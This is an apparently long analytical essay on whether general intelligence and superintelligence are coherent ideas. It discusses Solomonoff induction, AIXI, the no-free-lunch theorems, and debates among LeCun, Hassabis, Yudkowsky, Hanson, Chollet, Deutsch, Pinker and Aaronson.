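Solomonoff's weights are a form of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski object to basing a definition of intelligence on this principle. They find "simplicity" too vague, and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Nature contains simple things, such as elementary particles, and complex things, such as the animals made of them. They also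 ask why scientists should choose one hypothesis when they could report what follows from every plausible one.

Parts of this objection do not apply to Solomonoff's predictor. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, and its measure of simplicity is exact once someone has chosen a language. The limit on its mistakes does not assume that the world is simple, though it allows more mistakes when the shortest program for the data is longer.

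Some preference for short programs is also unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of each length, and the weights cannot add up to more than 1, so very long programs must get very small weights. But this does not justify halving the weight for every extra bit. Sterkenburg argues that the predictor is reliable because it gives every hypothesis some weight, and that the preference for simplicity adds nothing to this reliability. If he is right, Occam's razor is less important to the theory than either its defenders or Dominitz and Manski suppose.

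The objection is much stronger for data that never arrive. Dominitz and Manski give the example of the US government's monthly household survey, which had a response rate of 67% in July 2025. If 60% of respondents to such a survey answer "yes" to a question, the true figure for the whole sample could be anywhere from 40% to 73%, depending on what the others would have said. Surveying more people with the same response rate would not narrow this range. Nothing in the data supports the simplest hypothesis, which is that the others are like those who responded and the true figure is therefore 60%. Medical trials have a similar problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another.

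Solomonoff's theorem does not help in such cases, because it limits mistakes about symbols that the predictor eventually observes, and here the outcome stays hidden. A machine would need either a different kind of evidence, such as tax records for people who did not answer a question about income, or an assumption it could not check.

### What an ideal that nobody can build is worth

Supporters of AIXI take it to show that general intelligence is a well-defined idea. A single formula covers chess, mazes, conversation and every other computable environment, so one method can learn them all without contradiction. This answers the claim that "general intelligence" refers to nothing. However, Leike and Hutter's results show that the formula defines a different agent for each programming language, and that some of these agents are useless. To pick an intelligent one, people have to judge which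 environments are likely, because the theory does not settle this.

Sceptics reply that a formula nobody can compute is no evidence about physical machines. AIXI has unlimited computing time and is separate from its environment. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, so its surroundings can damage it or switch it off. AIXI cannot exactly represent being part of its environment, because it considers only computable environments and a world containing AIXI would not be computable.

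The sceptics are right that AIXI does not show that a powerful general machine is feasible. But the proof that AIXI is uncomputable does not count against such a machine, because it applies only to an agent that gets the best possible result from every computable environment. A machine could fall far short of that standard, as people do, and still be much more capable than they are. A machine with limited computing power also has to ignore most hypotheses from the start, so its success depends on whether the ones it keeps suit its environment.

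## From 1994: the no-free-lunch theorems and the case against generality

In 1994 the computer scientist Cullen Schaffer published what he called a conservation law for learning. When every possible problem counts equally, a learning method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others, and the gains and losses cancel exactly. David Wolpert, who later proved the limits on inference devices, had reached a version of this result in 1992 and published a fuller one in 1996. The following year he and William Macready proved a similar result for search. Computer scientists call these results the no-free-lunch theorems. Critics of general intelligence cite them as proof that no method can be good at everything.

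### What Schaffer, Wolpert and Macready proved

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of porridge to illustrate the theorem about learning. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose the kind fully determines whether the porridge tastes good, and someone has tried six kinds and found them all bad. The other two kinds, A and B, could each be good or bad, which leaves four possibilities. The table shows how many errors each of three guesses would contain.

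| Truth about A and B | Guess: both bad | Guess: both good | Guess: A bad, B good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A bad, B good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A good, B bad | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both good | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each guess makes no errors in one case, one error in two cases and two errors in one case. The average is one error in two, the same as tossing a coin. On this average, expecting more bad porridge after six bad bowls is no better than expecting the opposite, even though it seems sensible.

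The theorem holds for any finite number of inputs if every way of labelling them has the same weight, only errors on unseen inputs count, and all errors are equally bad. Wolpert's version also covers cases where labels are partly random or some inputs come up more often than others.

Wolpert and Macready's theorem concerns optimisers. Suppose an optimiser searches three candidates, each of which scores 0 or 1, so there are eight ways to assign the scores. It may choose its next candidate based on the scores so far, but it never tries the same one twice. If two assignments produced the same sequence of scores, the optimiser would have tried the same candidates in the same order both times, so the two assignments would be identical. The eight assignments must therefore produce all eight possible sequences, once each. So every optimiser finds its first 1 on the first try in four cases, on the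 second in two, on the third in one, and never in one.

In general, for any two search methods a and b,

Σ P(s | f, m, a) = Σ P(s | f, m, b), summed over every possible scoring f,

where P is the probability that a method sees the sequence of scores s in its first m tries. A search that moves towards better scores is no better on this average than one that moves towards worse ones. The theorem assumes finitely many candidates and scores, gives every scoring equal weight, and ignores both repeated tries and the time needed to choose each candidate.

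### A proof by counting

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a simple version of the learning theorem. Suppose a function gives each of n inputs one of k values, and a learner has seen the values at m of them. Each of the remaining n − m inputs could have any of the k values, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. If we also fix the value at one unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions are left, whichever value we choose. Each possible prediction for that input is therefore correct for the same number of functions that fit the data.

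In their example of a hidden rule on the numbers from 0 to 18, described earlier, the learner has seen that the rule leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, so n and k are both 19 and m is 3. The formulas give 19¹⁶ functions that fit, 19¹⁵ of them for each possible value at 0.

Restricting the learner to a smaller family of functions does not necessarily help. Suppose the family contains only cubic formulas, in the arithmetic that wraps round after 18. There are 19⁴, or 130,321, of these. Exactly 19 fit the three observations, and each gives a different value at 0, so all 19 values are still possible there.

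The family of straight lines, ax + b, has only 361 members, and the one that fits predicts 0. The family x³ − 4x² + ax + b also has 361 members, but the one that fits predicts 9. Learning theorists recommend small families because a member that does well on the data is then unlikely to have done so by luck. This applies equally to both families, provided the learner chose the family before seeing the data.

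Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built the second family to fit the observations, which feels like cheating. But someone could have chosen it before seeing the observations, and the theory gives no reason to reject that choice. Preferring straight lines is an inductive bias. It would do badly on the function that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten, which most people would also call simple.

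### Why past problems do not settle the matter

People usually defend such a bias by pointing out that it has worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that learning which bias works is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies. Suppose a learner has solved 999 problems like this one, and the function left all numbers unchanged every time. The thousandth problem could still involve any of the 19¹⁹ possible functions. Of all the lists of a thousand problems that begin with those 999, exactly one ends with each function.

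The same limit applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from numbers to numbers. One number comes up each day, and only the creatures whose function leaves it unchanged survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions were equally common at the start, the survivors would be right about those three numbers, but only one in nineteen of them would survive a new number on the fourth day, the same rate as on the first.

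They suggest that real evolution did better because some functions were more common than others from the start. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which favored the functions that simple machines compute. On this account, experience can only improve a bias that already exists.

David Hume made a similar argument about induction in the eighteenth century. He argued that logic alone cannot show that the future will resemble the past, and that an appeal to experience assumes what it is meant to prove. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the no-free-lunch theorems as a mathematical form of the first half of his argument. If the theorems ruled out intelligent machines, they would also rule out intelligent people, at least assuming some fixed rule connects what people observe with what they predict.

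### The real world is not a random draw

The theorems depend on giving every possible problem equal weight. In 1995 Bharat Rao, Diana Gordon and William Spears pointed out that this amounts to labelling each unseen input by a coin toss. They said this defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". All methods are equal in such a universe because none can work.

Wolpert agreed that real-world problems are probably not all equally likely, and that some methods do better in practice. But he argued that anyone who relies on a method must first show that the true distribution of problems suits it. If we average over all possible distributions, every method again performs equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average weights all distributions equally, just as the first weighted all problems equally, and that Wolpert gave no reason for either choice.

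Equal weights are not neutral either, because they imply very strong beliefs about the world. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz notes that a forecaster who gives equal weight to every endless sequence of 0s and 1s is certain in advance that half the symbols will be 1s and that no program could produce the sequence.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data look like a random draw. The chance that a random list of labels can be shortened by 100 bits or more is at most 2⁻⁹⁹, however long the list is. They trained neural networks to predict the labels in real collections of images and tables, then added up the bits needed to store the compressed network and correct its errors. For most of the collections, the total was far smaller than the plain list of labels.

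They also looked for a preference for simplicity in the networks themselves. In one experiment, they turned each row of data tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into a picture, with one number per pixel, and gave the pictures to a network designed for photographs. The network predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. In another, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas to generate them.

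A third experiment used untrained versions of an older model, GPT-2, with random internal settings. They produced simple repeating patterns of 0s and 1s far more often than complicated ones. By the argument about past problems, the first bias cannot come from data, and here the design of the network provides it.

All of this shows that one kind of learner can suit many of the problems people care about, but not that the next problem will be similar. Ebtekar and colleagues object that Goldblum and colleagues argue from past success and don't specify the language in which the data count as simple. Both objections are correct, but they apply to all learning from experience, so they give no special reason to doubt machines.

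A different version of the theorem states its result without averages: every learner fails on some problem that another learner solves. Suppose all inputs are equally common and a learner has seen at most half of them. Averaged over all labellings, it gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so it is wrong on at least a quarter of all inputs. On at least one labelling, its error must be at least that high, and another learner that always produces this labelling would make no mistakes on it.

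This version applies even if the world isn't random, but only if a large share of the inputs are unseen. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that the amount of data a learner needs can depend on how widely the inputs are spread in practice. For example, 20 symptoms can occur in about a million combinations, but if nearly all patients have one of a few hundred combinations, a learner may need far fewer than a million examples.

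### Judging a method by the model it is given

Sterkenburg and Grünwald question the theorems' definition of a learning method as a fixed rule that turns data into predictions. Many standard methods also need a model as input, such as a list of rules that the user considers plausible. The user supplies the bias in this model, and we can ask whether the method uses that bias well.

One such method picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the data. If there are F rules and n examples, its expected error rate on new cases exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

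√(ln F / 2n).

With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. The guarantee holds whatever the truth is, if the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source. The opposite method of picking the rule with the most errors ends up close to the worst rule on the list, so the first method is clearly better relative to a given list.

This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. If each of a million inputs were labelled by a coin toss, the method would still come close to the best of a million rules, but even that rule would be barely better than guessing.

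The guarantee does not help a user choose which rules to put on the list. Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) accepts that no model has a justification that holds in every situation. But a user often has good local reasons for a model. For example, a doctor does not need a theory of the whole universe to justify expecting the risk of a disease to rise with age.

Users can also choose between models by testing them on data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picks the best, there is a more than 99% chance that its score will overstate its accuracy by less than 3.4 percentage points. Choosing the right specialist for a problem can therefore be automatic, as long as one of the candidates is suitable.

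### What it takes to beat a universal predictor

Ebtekar and colleagues reply without assuming anything about how problems are distributed. They start from Solomonoff's predictor, which gives shorter programs more weight. A program's length depends on the programming language, so they let every program consult whatever information the forecaster already has, such as the files on a computer and a copy of the World Wide Web. A long program then counts as short if a brief command can fetch it.

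They score predictors on a sequence of 0s and 1s by the rule in Sterkenburg's bound, under which a predictor loses one point when it gives the actual symbol a probability of 50%. They prove that a rival can beat this version of Solomonoff's predictor by at most the number of bits of information about the sequence that the rival's program adds to what the forecaster already has, plus a fixed constant.

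Suppose the sequence records the winners of 100 matches that nobody could forecast better than by tossing a coin. Solomonoff's predictor would lose about 100 points. A rival whose program contained the results would lose none, but only because it held 100 bits of information that Solomonoff's predictor did not have.

The proof has two steps.

1. Give Solomonoff's predictor access to the rival's program as well. The instruction "run the rival" is now short, so the rival has at least a fixed share of the total weight. The predictor therefore loses at most a fixed number of points more than the rival.
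2. Now take the rival's program away again. By definition, the points this costs are the information about the sequence that the program contains beyond what the forecaster already has.

The theorem depends heavily on how information is defined. It is powerful because of a further result in the paper, that no short program can create such information, even with random numbers. Every predictor still loses to some rival in some world. But to win by a wide margin, the rival must already contain part of the answer, and the forecaster could invent such a rival only by luck.

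The theorem does not guarantee good forecasts, because in a random world Solomonoff's predictor does as badly as any other. The theorem also covers only a forecaster that sees every outcome, not an agent whose choices determine what it sees.

The assumption of unlimited computation is more serious. The predictor is not computable, and the theorem treats anything that someone could eventually work out as already known. The divisors of a 1,000-digit number, for example, contain no new information in this sense, because a short program can find them by trying every candidate. Yet a rival with the divisors stored in its program could easily beat any real machine at predicting their digits. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The theorem leaves open how much more a real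 machine could gain from the same information by using a better method.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder, he thinks evolution specialised people and that their belief in their own generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to explore many sequences of moves. Computers mastered chess and calculus decades ago, but robots still cannot do what a cat can.

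Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that the no-free-lunch theorem matters in practice, because any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. His claim was about what such a system could learn in principle, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

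They largely agreed about the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both men said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. Their dispute is about whether any intelligence, human or machine, can be called "general".

LeCun's account of intelligence brings his view even closer to Hassabis's. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he holds that intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge. A system that could do this across many subjects would be close to what Hassabis calls general.

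### Adaptability as an alternative goal

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues developed LeCun's case in February 2026. They deny that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess, because although he plays better than other people, it is not hard to write programs that beat him. They argue that people can adapt very well, but only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for.

In their view, a definition of artificial general intelligence must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and no popular definition meets all three requirements. They argue that definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because people are not general. Definitions that cover every computable task are not feasible because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no single method is best for every problem, and because a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each.

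Neither reason is enough to rule out a general system. Such a system does not have to be the best at everything, just as someone who speaks six languages well need not be the best speaker of any. The argument about energy depends on every task needing its own share, but a child who learns long multiplication can multiply infinitely many pairs of numbers without learning each one separately. How many tasks a system can learn with finite resources therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common.

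Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can do harm when the tasks compete for the same parts of a network. So they expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it contains a specialist. This is plausible for two tasks with so little in common, and AlphaFold supports it. But the argument counts much more against the unity claim than against the machine claim, because a machine could contain many specialists.

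It is also compatible with the experiments of Goldblum and colleagues, because a general way of learning can produce specialised systems. The experiments showed that one design suits many subjects when engineers train it separately on each.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as an alternative goal. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure this intelligence by how fast the system learns new tasks, which is close to François Chollet's measure of intelligence. They favour building it with systems that learn from unlabelled data and form internal models of how the world behaves.

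Speed of learning is a sensible measure, since nobody can test a machine on every task in advance. But the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it too. A method that learns some tasks quickly must learn others slowly, so the result depends on which tasks the testers choose. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the choice to tasks with "utility", which they leave others to define. Defenders of general intelligence similarly limit their claims to a wide range of goals instead of all possible goals. The new term is clearer about learning, but many people would call what it describes general intelligence.

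### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence only relative to a family of tasks, the frequency of each task, a way of scoring, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. A system must meet nine conditions, including succeeding at most of the tasks, learning new ones quickly, combining its skills, and judging how likely it is to succeed.

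Majumdar proves that a system can meet the definition for one mix of tasks and fail it for another. For example, a system that does one task well and another badly could meet the definition if only the first task came up, but fail it if only the second did. By similar reasoning, the highest average score a system can guarantee for every possible mix is its score on its worst task. Majumdar concludes that absolute claims about artificial general intelligence are "not false but undefined".

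The proofs are correct, and the demand to name the tasks is reasonable. But generality can be relative to a set of tasks and still be real and important. A master key that opens every door in a building is clearly more general than a key that opens only one of them, even though it can't open every lock in the world.

Another of Majumdar's theorems is meant to show that generality is fragile, because an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy it. The proof adds more cases of a task that the system fails. The claim about arbitrarily small changes holds only for a system that is already at the limit of allowed failures. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails on 1%, replacing less than 4% of the tasks cannot push the failure rate above 5%.

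Majumdar also argues, on the model of Rice's theorem, that no program can correctly determine for every system whether it has general intelligence. But Rice's theorem does not cover what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and Majumdar's definition includes a time limit. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester could in principle run the system on all of them. Even where the theorem applies, it would not rule out showing that a particular system qualifies.

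*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) uses the no-free-lunch theorem more narrowly. It treats a language model's false statements as failures to generalise and argues that they can never be eliminated. The theorem supports this for a model that must answer every question, but it gives no error rate for the questions people ask. A model that may reply "I don't know" can also avoid many of the errors.

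### Testing the counting argument

In their reply to Hassabis, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even if the human brain is roughly a Turing machine, finite memory, time and attention restrict it to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Suppose, for example, that whether a patient has a certain disease depends on which of 20 symptoms they have. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of symptoms. A function gives a yes-or-no answer for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions. A device with 1,000 bits of memory can be in only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and in each state it computes at most one function. It can therefore compute fewer than one in 10³¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the functions. Even if it only has to match a function on 90% of the combinations, it can do so for fewer than one function in 2⁵⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰.

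The arithmetic is right, but nearly all the missing functions are ones nobody would ask about. To ask about a function, a person has to specify it. A definition of 100 characters takes 800 bits, so at most 2⁸⁰⁰ functions have definitions that short, far fewer than the device's possible states. With a built-in interpreter and some working space, the device could store any of these definitions. A typical function has no definition much shorter than the full list of its million answers, which would fill about 131,000 characters and look like the record of a million coin tosses.

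People can also specify a function by referring to something in the world. "Which combinations of these 20 genes cause the disease?" is a short question, but its answer might be long. If each gene raises or lowers the risk by its own fixed amount, the answer takes only 20 numbers of 10 bits each, which fit easily on the device. If every combination had its own unrelated effect, the device could not store the answer, and doctors could not learn it without examining patients with each of the million combinations. Medical research works because the effects of different combinations are usually related.

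Larger memories help only up to a point. The full list of answers for 20 inputs takes 128 kilobytes, which any phone can store. For 300 inputs, the list would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, roughly twice Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the observable universe. Any machine that can be built must therefore rely on structure to solve large problems, as people do.

Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory answers the counting argument, because a machine with enough memory can store the full list of answers for any finite number of inputs. But the appeal does not answer the no-free-lunch theorems. Without a suitable bias, a learner has no basis for predicting the answers for inputs it has not seen, however much memory it has. "Enough data" might then have to mean every input. For sequences that never end, no amount of data is enough, since Putnam proved that every computable predictor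 misses some computable pattern.

No computer is "capable of learning anything computable" if that means discovering every computable pattern from observations, and neither is the brain if a computer could reproduce its predictions. The claim is true if learning includes being given the right program, because a universal machine can run any program. But a laptop with unlimited memory could do that too, so this ability cannot be what makes people more general than laptops.

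Hassabis's remark about what people have achieved is better evidence. Physics is a stronger example than chess, because people designed chess to suit human minds and nobody designed the laws of physics. People have learned how atoms behave, though this knowledge played no part in our ancestors' survival. Evolution therefore cannot have adapted the brain to atomic physics in particular, so a bias that suited hunting and gathering must also suit problems very different from those that shaped it.

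## 2008 to 2023: the dispute over whether superintelligence could exist

People learn physics with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, so some minds are general in a useful sense. Between 2008 and 2023, researchers and writers from several fields argued, mostly in essays and on blogs, about the separate question of whether any mind could be far more capable than a person. Some sceptics thought superintelligence would be impractical to build, and others thought the word had no clear meaning.

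### Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to say exactly what a more intelligent mind would have more of. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from the rarity of good outcomes. Almost every arrangement of the atoms in a Toyota Corolla would fail to be a car at all, so whoever designed the Corolla hit a tiny target. To measure such a feat, we count all the possible outcomes, and then those that the optimiser would rate at least as highly as the one it achieved. Then

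optimisation power in bits = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good).

Suppose a driver wants a short route for delivering parcels to ten addresses, which she can visit in 3,628,800 different orders. If her route is among the best 3,500, a random order would do as well about once in a thousand tries, so she has exerted about 10 bits of optimisation power. If it is among the best four, the chance is 1 in 907,200, or about 20 bits.

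The measure does not require knowing how the optimiser works. In Yudkowsky's example, someone playing against Deep Blue can predict that the computer will win without being able to predict its moves. By the same reasoning, people could recognise a superintelligence from its results without understanding its methods.

The number of bits depends on which outcomes we count. Suppose only 10,000 of the driver's possible routes never cross themselves, and the best four are among them. If we count only those 10,000, her 20 bits become 11. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this dependence explicit by comparing an agent's result with a default, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. Yudkowsky accepts in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to approximate.

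Optimisation power differs from intelligence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that exhaustive search would usually score highest on optimisation power. Wealth raises the score too. *playing taboo with intelligence* imagines Bill Gates giving someone ten billion dollars, which lets them achieve many more goals without making them any cleverer. Yudkowsky therefore suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He also requires an intelligent system to work in many domains. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person who watches them can learn to build both. His full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization".

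The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense, and said we should ask how a system's output changes as its inputs change. Random guessing shows he is right. The best of a thousand random guesses earns about 11 bits on average, and the best of a million earns about 21. Per guess, the longer search looks about 500 times less intelligent, although both searches use the same method. A program that made only one guess would score higher per guess than either. A fair comparison has to give the systems the same resources.

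The measure therefore gives "more intelligent" an exact meaning for a given task, set of possible outcomes and budget. It has no rule for combining scores from different tasks, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence combines them using weights that depend on the choice of programming language.

### Hanson's theory of betterness

Yudkowsky also argued that an AI system able to improve its own design might become superintelligent very quickly, a possibility known as an intelligence explosion. He and Hanson debated this at length in late 2008. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with few resources finds one big innovation in AI software and its system then rapidly finds many more.

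Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across many organisations. In 2008 he imagined a company that planned to outgrow the rest of the economy by making tools to improve its other tools. Tools do help people make better tools, but few investors would believe the plan.

In 2011 Hanson parodied the argument. People want to be better at many things, and getting better at improvement itself would help with all of them. So, in his parody, someone who discovered a general theory of betterness could use it to improve their own ability to improve, and soon surpass everyone else. This is absurd because "better" only summarises many separate merits, and no single change improves tea, cars and marriages. Hanson thought "intelligence" was much the same kind of summary.

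The parody shows that having a word for a quality does not mean there is a mechanism behind it. But as one of his critics replied, mental abilities might share a mechanism even though tea and cars do not. The disagreement therefore depends partly on an empirical question, whether a single change can improve many mental abilities at once.

The writer Scott Alexander argued that superintelligence could exist in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He compared intelligence to strength, which also consists of many abilities that tend to go together. The strength of a person's two hands correlates at 0.76, and verbal and maths scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72. We cannot say whether the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, but Tyson is certainly stronger than Alexander's grandmother.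 Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Einstein was more intelligent than Beethoven, but he was more intelligent than a toddler.

Thomson used dice to show that such correlations can arise without a single common cause, so they don't settle the matter. Alexander's evidence from engineering is stronger. Many researchers expected that progress would require building in expert knowledge of language or vision by hand. OpenAI mostly trained larger networks on more text, and each version improved at a wide range of tasks. Adding computing power and data is therefore a general way to improve AI systems, whereas there is no such general way to increase "betterness". Hanson may still be right about the route to better systems, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a large number of small improvements.

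### Armstrong's specialised minds

Even if general intelligence exists, a specialist might be more powerful for the same resources. Armstrong (2014), in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, illustrates this with minds that have three abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. A mind's power is the product of its three scores, so a very low score in one ability greatly reduces its power.

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
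|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

Armstrong assumes that all three minds take equal effort to build. The most specialised one is then the most powerful, even though the formula penalises weaknesses. He also assumes that specialists are hard to combine. Joining a social genius (100, 5, 5) to a spatial genius (5, 100, 5) might produce only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205. If the combined mind had kept the best score of each, its power would have been 50,000.

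The conclusion depends on the assumption about effort. If the effort needed were instead the sum of the three scores, the social genius would require an effort of 110, and the same effort spread evenly would give about 37 in each ability and a power of roughly 49,000. Armstrong presents his assumption about effort as something that could be true, without evidence that it is.

A commenter, Wei Dai, thought evolution was evidence against the idea that specialists need fewer resources than generalists. If they did, natural selection should have filled every niche with specialists. Instead, people became chemical engineers and programmers before evolution produced any animal specialised for either job. Armstrong answered that most animals are highly specialised, and that people would score poorly on a measure like the one behind AIXI. Both points are correct, but neither explains how a single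 generalist species came to fill so many niches.

Armstrong still believed that general intelligence was possible, but he thought researchers should lower their expectations because they had hoped for general systems since 1956 and had instead produced narrow ones, such as chess programs. His conclusion was reasonable in 2014. By the same reasoning, researchers should raise their expectations when a single system learns to do many things.

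### Kelly and Chollet on minds and their surroundings

In 2017 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his website, The Technium. He argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, but nobody would call it smarter than a person. Kelly adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. He compares this to physical machines, which collectively outrun and outlift people, though no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

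*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, finds Kelly's case unconvincing. The many dimensions of intelligence prevent us from ranking a human and a machine only when each leads on some of them. A machine that led on all of them would be more intelligent however we weighted them. Trade-offs also apply mainly when resources are fixed, as they are for a brain that has to fit inside a skull, but a company can expand a data centre by adding another building.

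Kelly also asked why people assume that the limit of intelligence lies far above us, and he found no evidence that AI was improving exponentially. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to surpass people, told him that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computation. Barak later made a similar point in a comment on Aaronson's blog, noting that a model 100 times larger cost about 10,000 times as much to train. Diminishing returns make superintelligence more expensive and delay it, but they do not set an upper limit on ability.

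Later in 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet made a different argument in an essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain put in an octopus, for example, would probably not survive for long. People solve hard problems using language, books and tools that earlier generations left them, so he argued that improving the brain alone would soon bring little benefit, like speeding up only one conveyor belt in a factory. He added that scientists already improve their own tools, yet scientific progress looks roughly linear even though the number of researchers grows exponentially.

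In his reply, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind had announced that October. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games or using the knowledge people had built up over thousands of years. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

This refutes the idea that a machine must always absorb human culture to surpass people, but Go is an unusually favourable case. The program had a perfect simulation of its environment and could play millions of games. No one has such a simulation of a human cell. Chollet was right that a mind needs a suitable environment, but he did not show that people already make the best possible use of theirs. A chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn algebra, so the brain matters too.

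### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch has a more optimistic reason for doubting superintelligence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind could. His argument resembles the one about universal Turing machines, which is that a computer able to run every program can do anything another computer can, given enough time and memory. Similarly, a mind that can create and criticise explanations of any kind can be surpassed only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with computers.

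*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), a collection of objections with replies, quotes Deutsch, who sees "no reason to single out AI as a mould-breaking technology" because billions of human minds already exist. The reply is that digital minds would have great advantages merely from being fast, easy to copy and able to share goals.

Deutsch's theory is compatible with this reply. If he is right, people could follow any explanation a machine had, given enough time and help. But a mind a million times faster, with far more memory, could still greatly exceed human performance in virtually every field, which is all that superintelligence requires.

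Many minds also do not simply add up to a greater one. In *New report* (2013), an outline of his paper on the subject, Yudkowsky cites Garry Kasparov's 1999 game against "the World", in which Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. One game is weak evidence, though, and voting is a poor way to combine ideas. Copies of a single program might coordinate much better than strangers do.

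### Pinker's gadgets and Aaronson's Einstein

The fullest exchange on whether superintelligence makes sense took place in summer 2022. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response, and Pinker's reply.

Pinker objects that most descriptions of artificial general intelligence are either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical. He defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". For example, a basketball strategy may be clever if a team wants to win but stupid if it wants to lose, and it may work under professional rules but fail under college ones. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that the future will bring "better and better gadgets" instead of one all-powerful algorithm.

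Pinker's basketball example supports his conclusion less than it seems to. A player who knows how to win a game also knows how to lose it, and can learn a new set of rules in an afternoon. The strategies differ, but most of the knowledge behind them is the same. Pinker's conclusion follows only if each goal requires its own mechanism and someone to design it. A single learning mechanism could serve many goals, as it does in people.

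Aaronson admits he cannot define superintelligence, but offers an example that nearly everyone would accept. It is an AI system that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would have the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak. If we added similar versions of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen, and let thousands of copies work together, they would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth.

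The example relies on the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a form of computation. If the theory is true, a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, and a faster computer could run the simulation faster. Aaronson does not expect engineers to build AI this way. He uses the example only to argue that whether people can build a superintelligence is now an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

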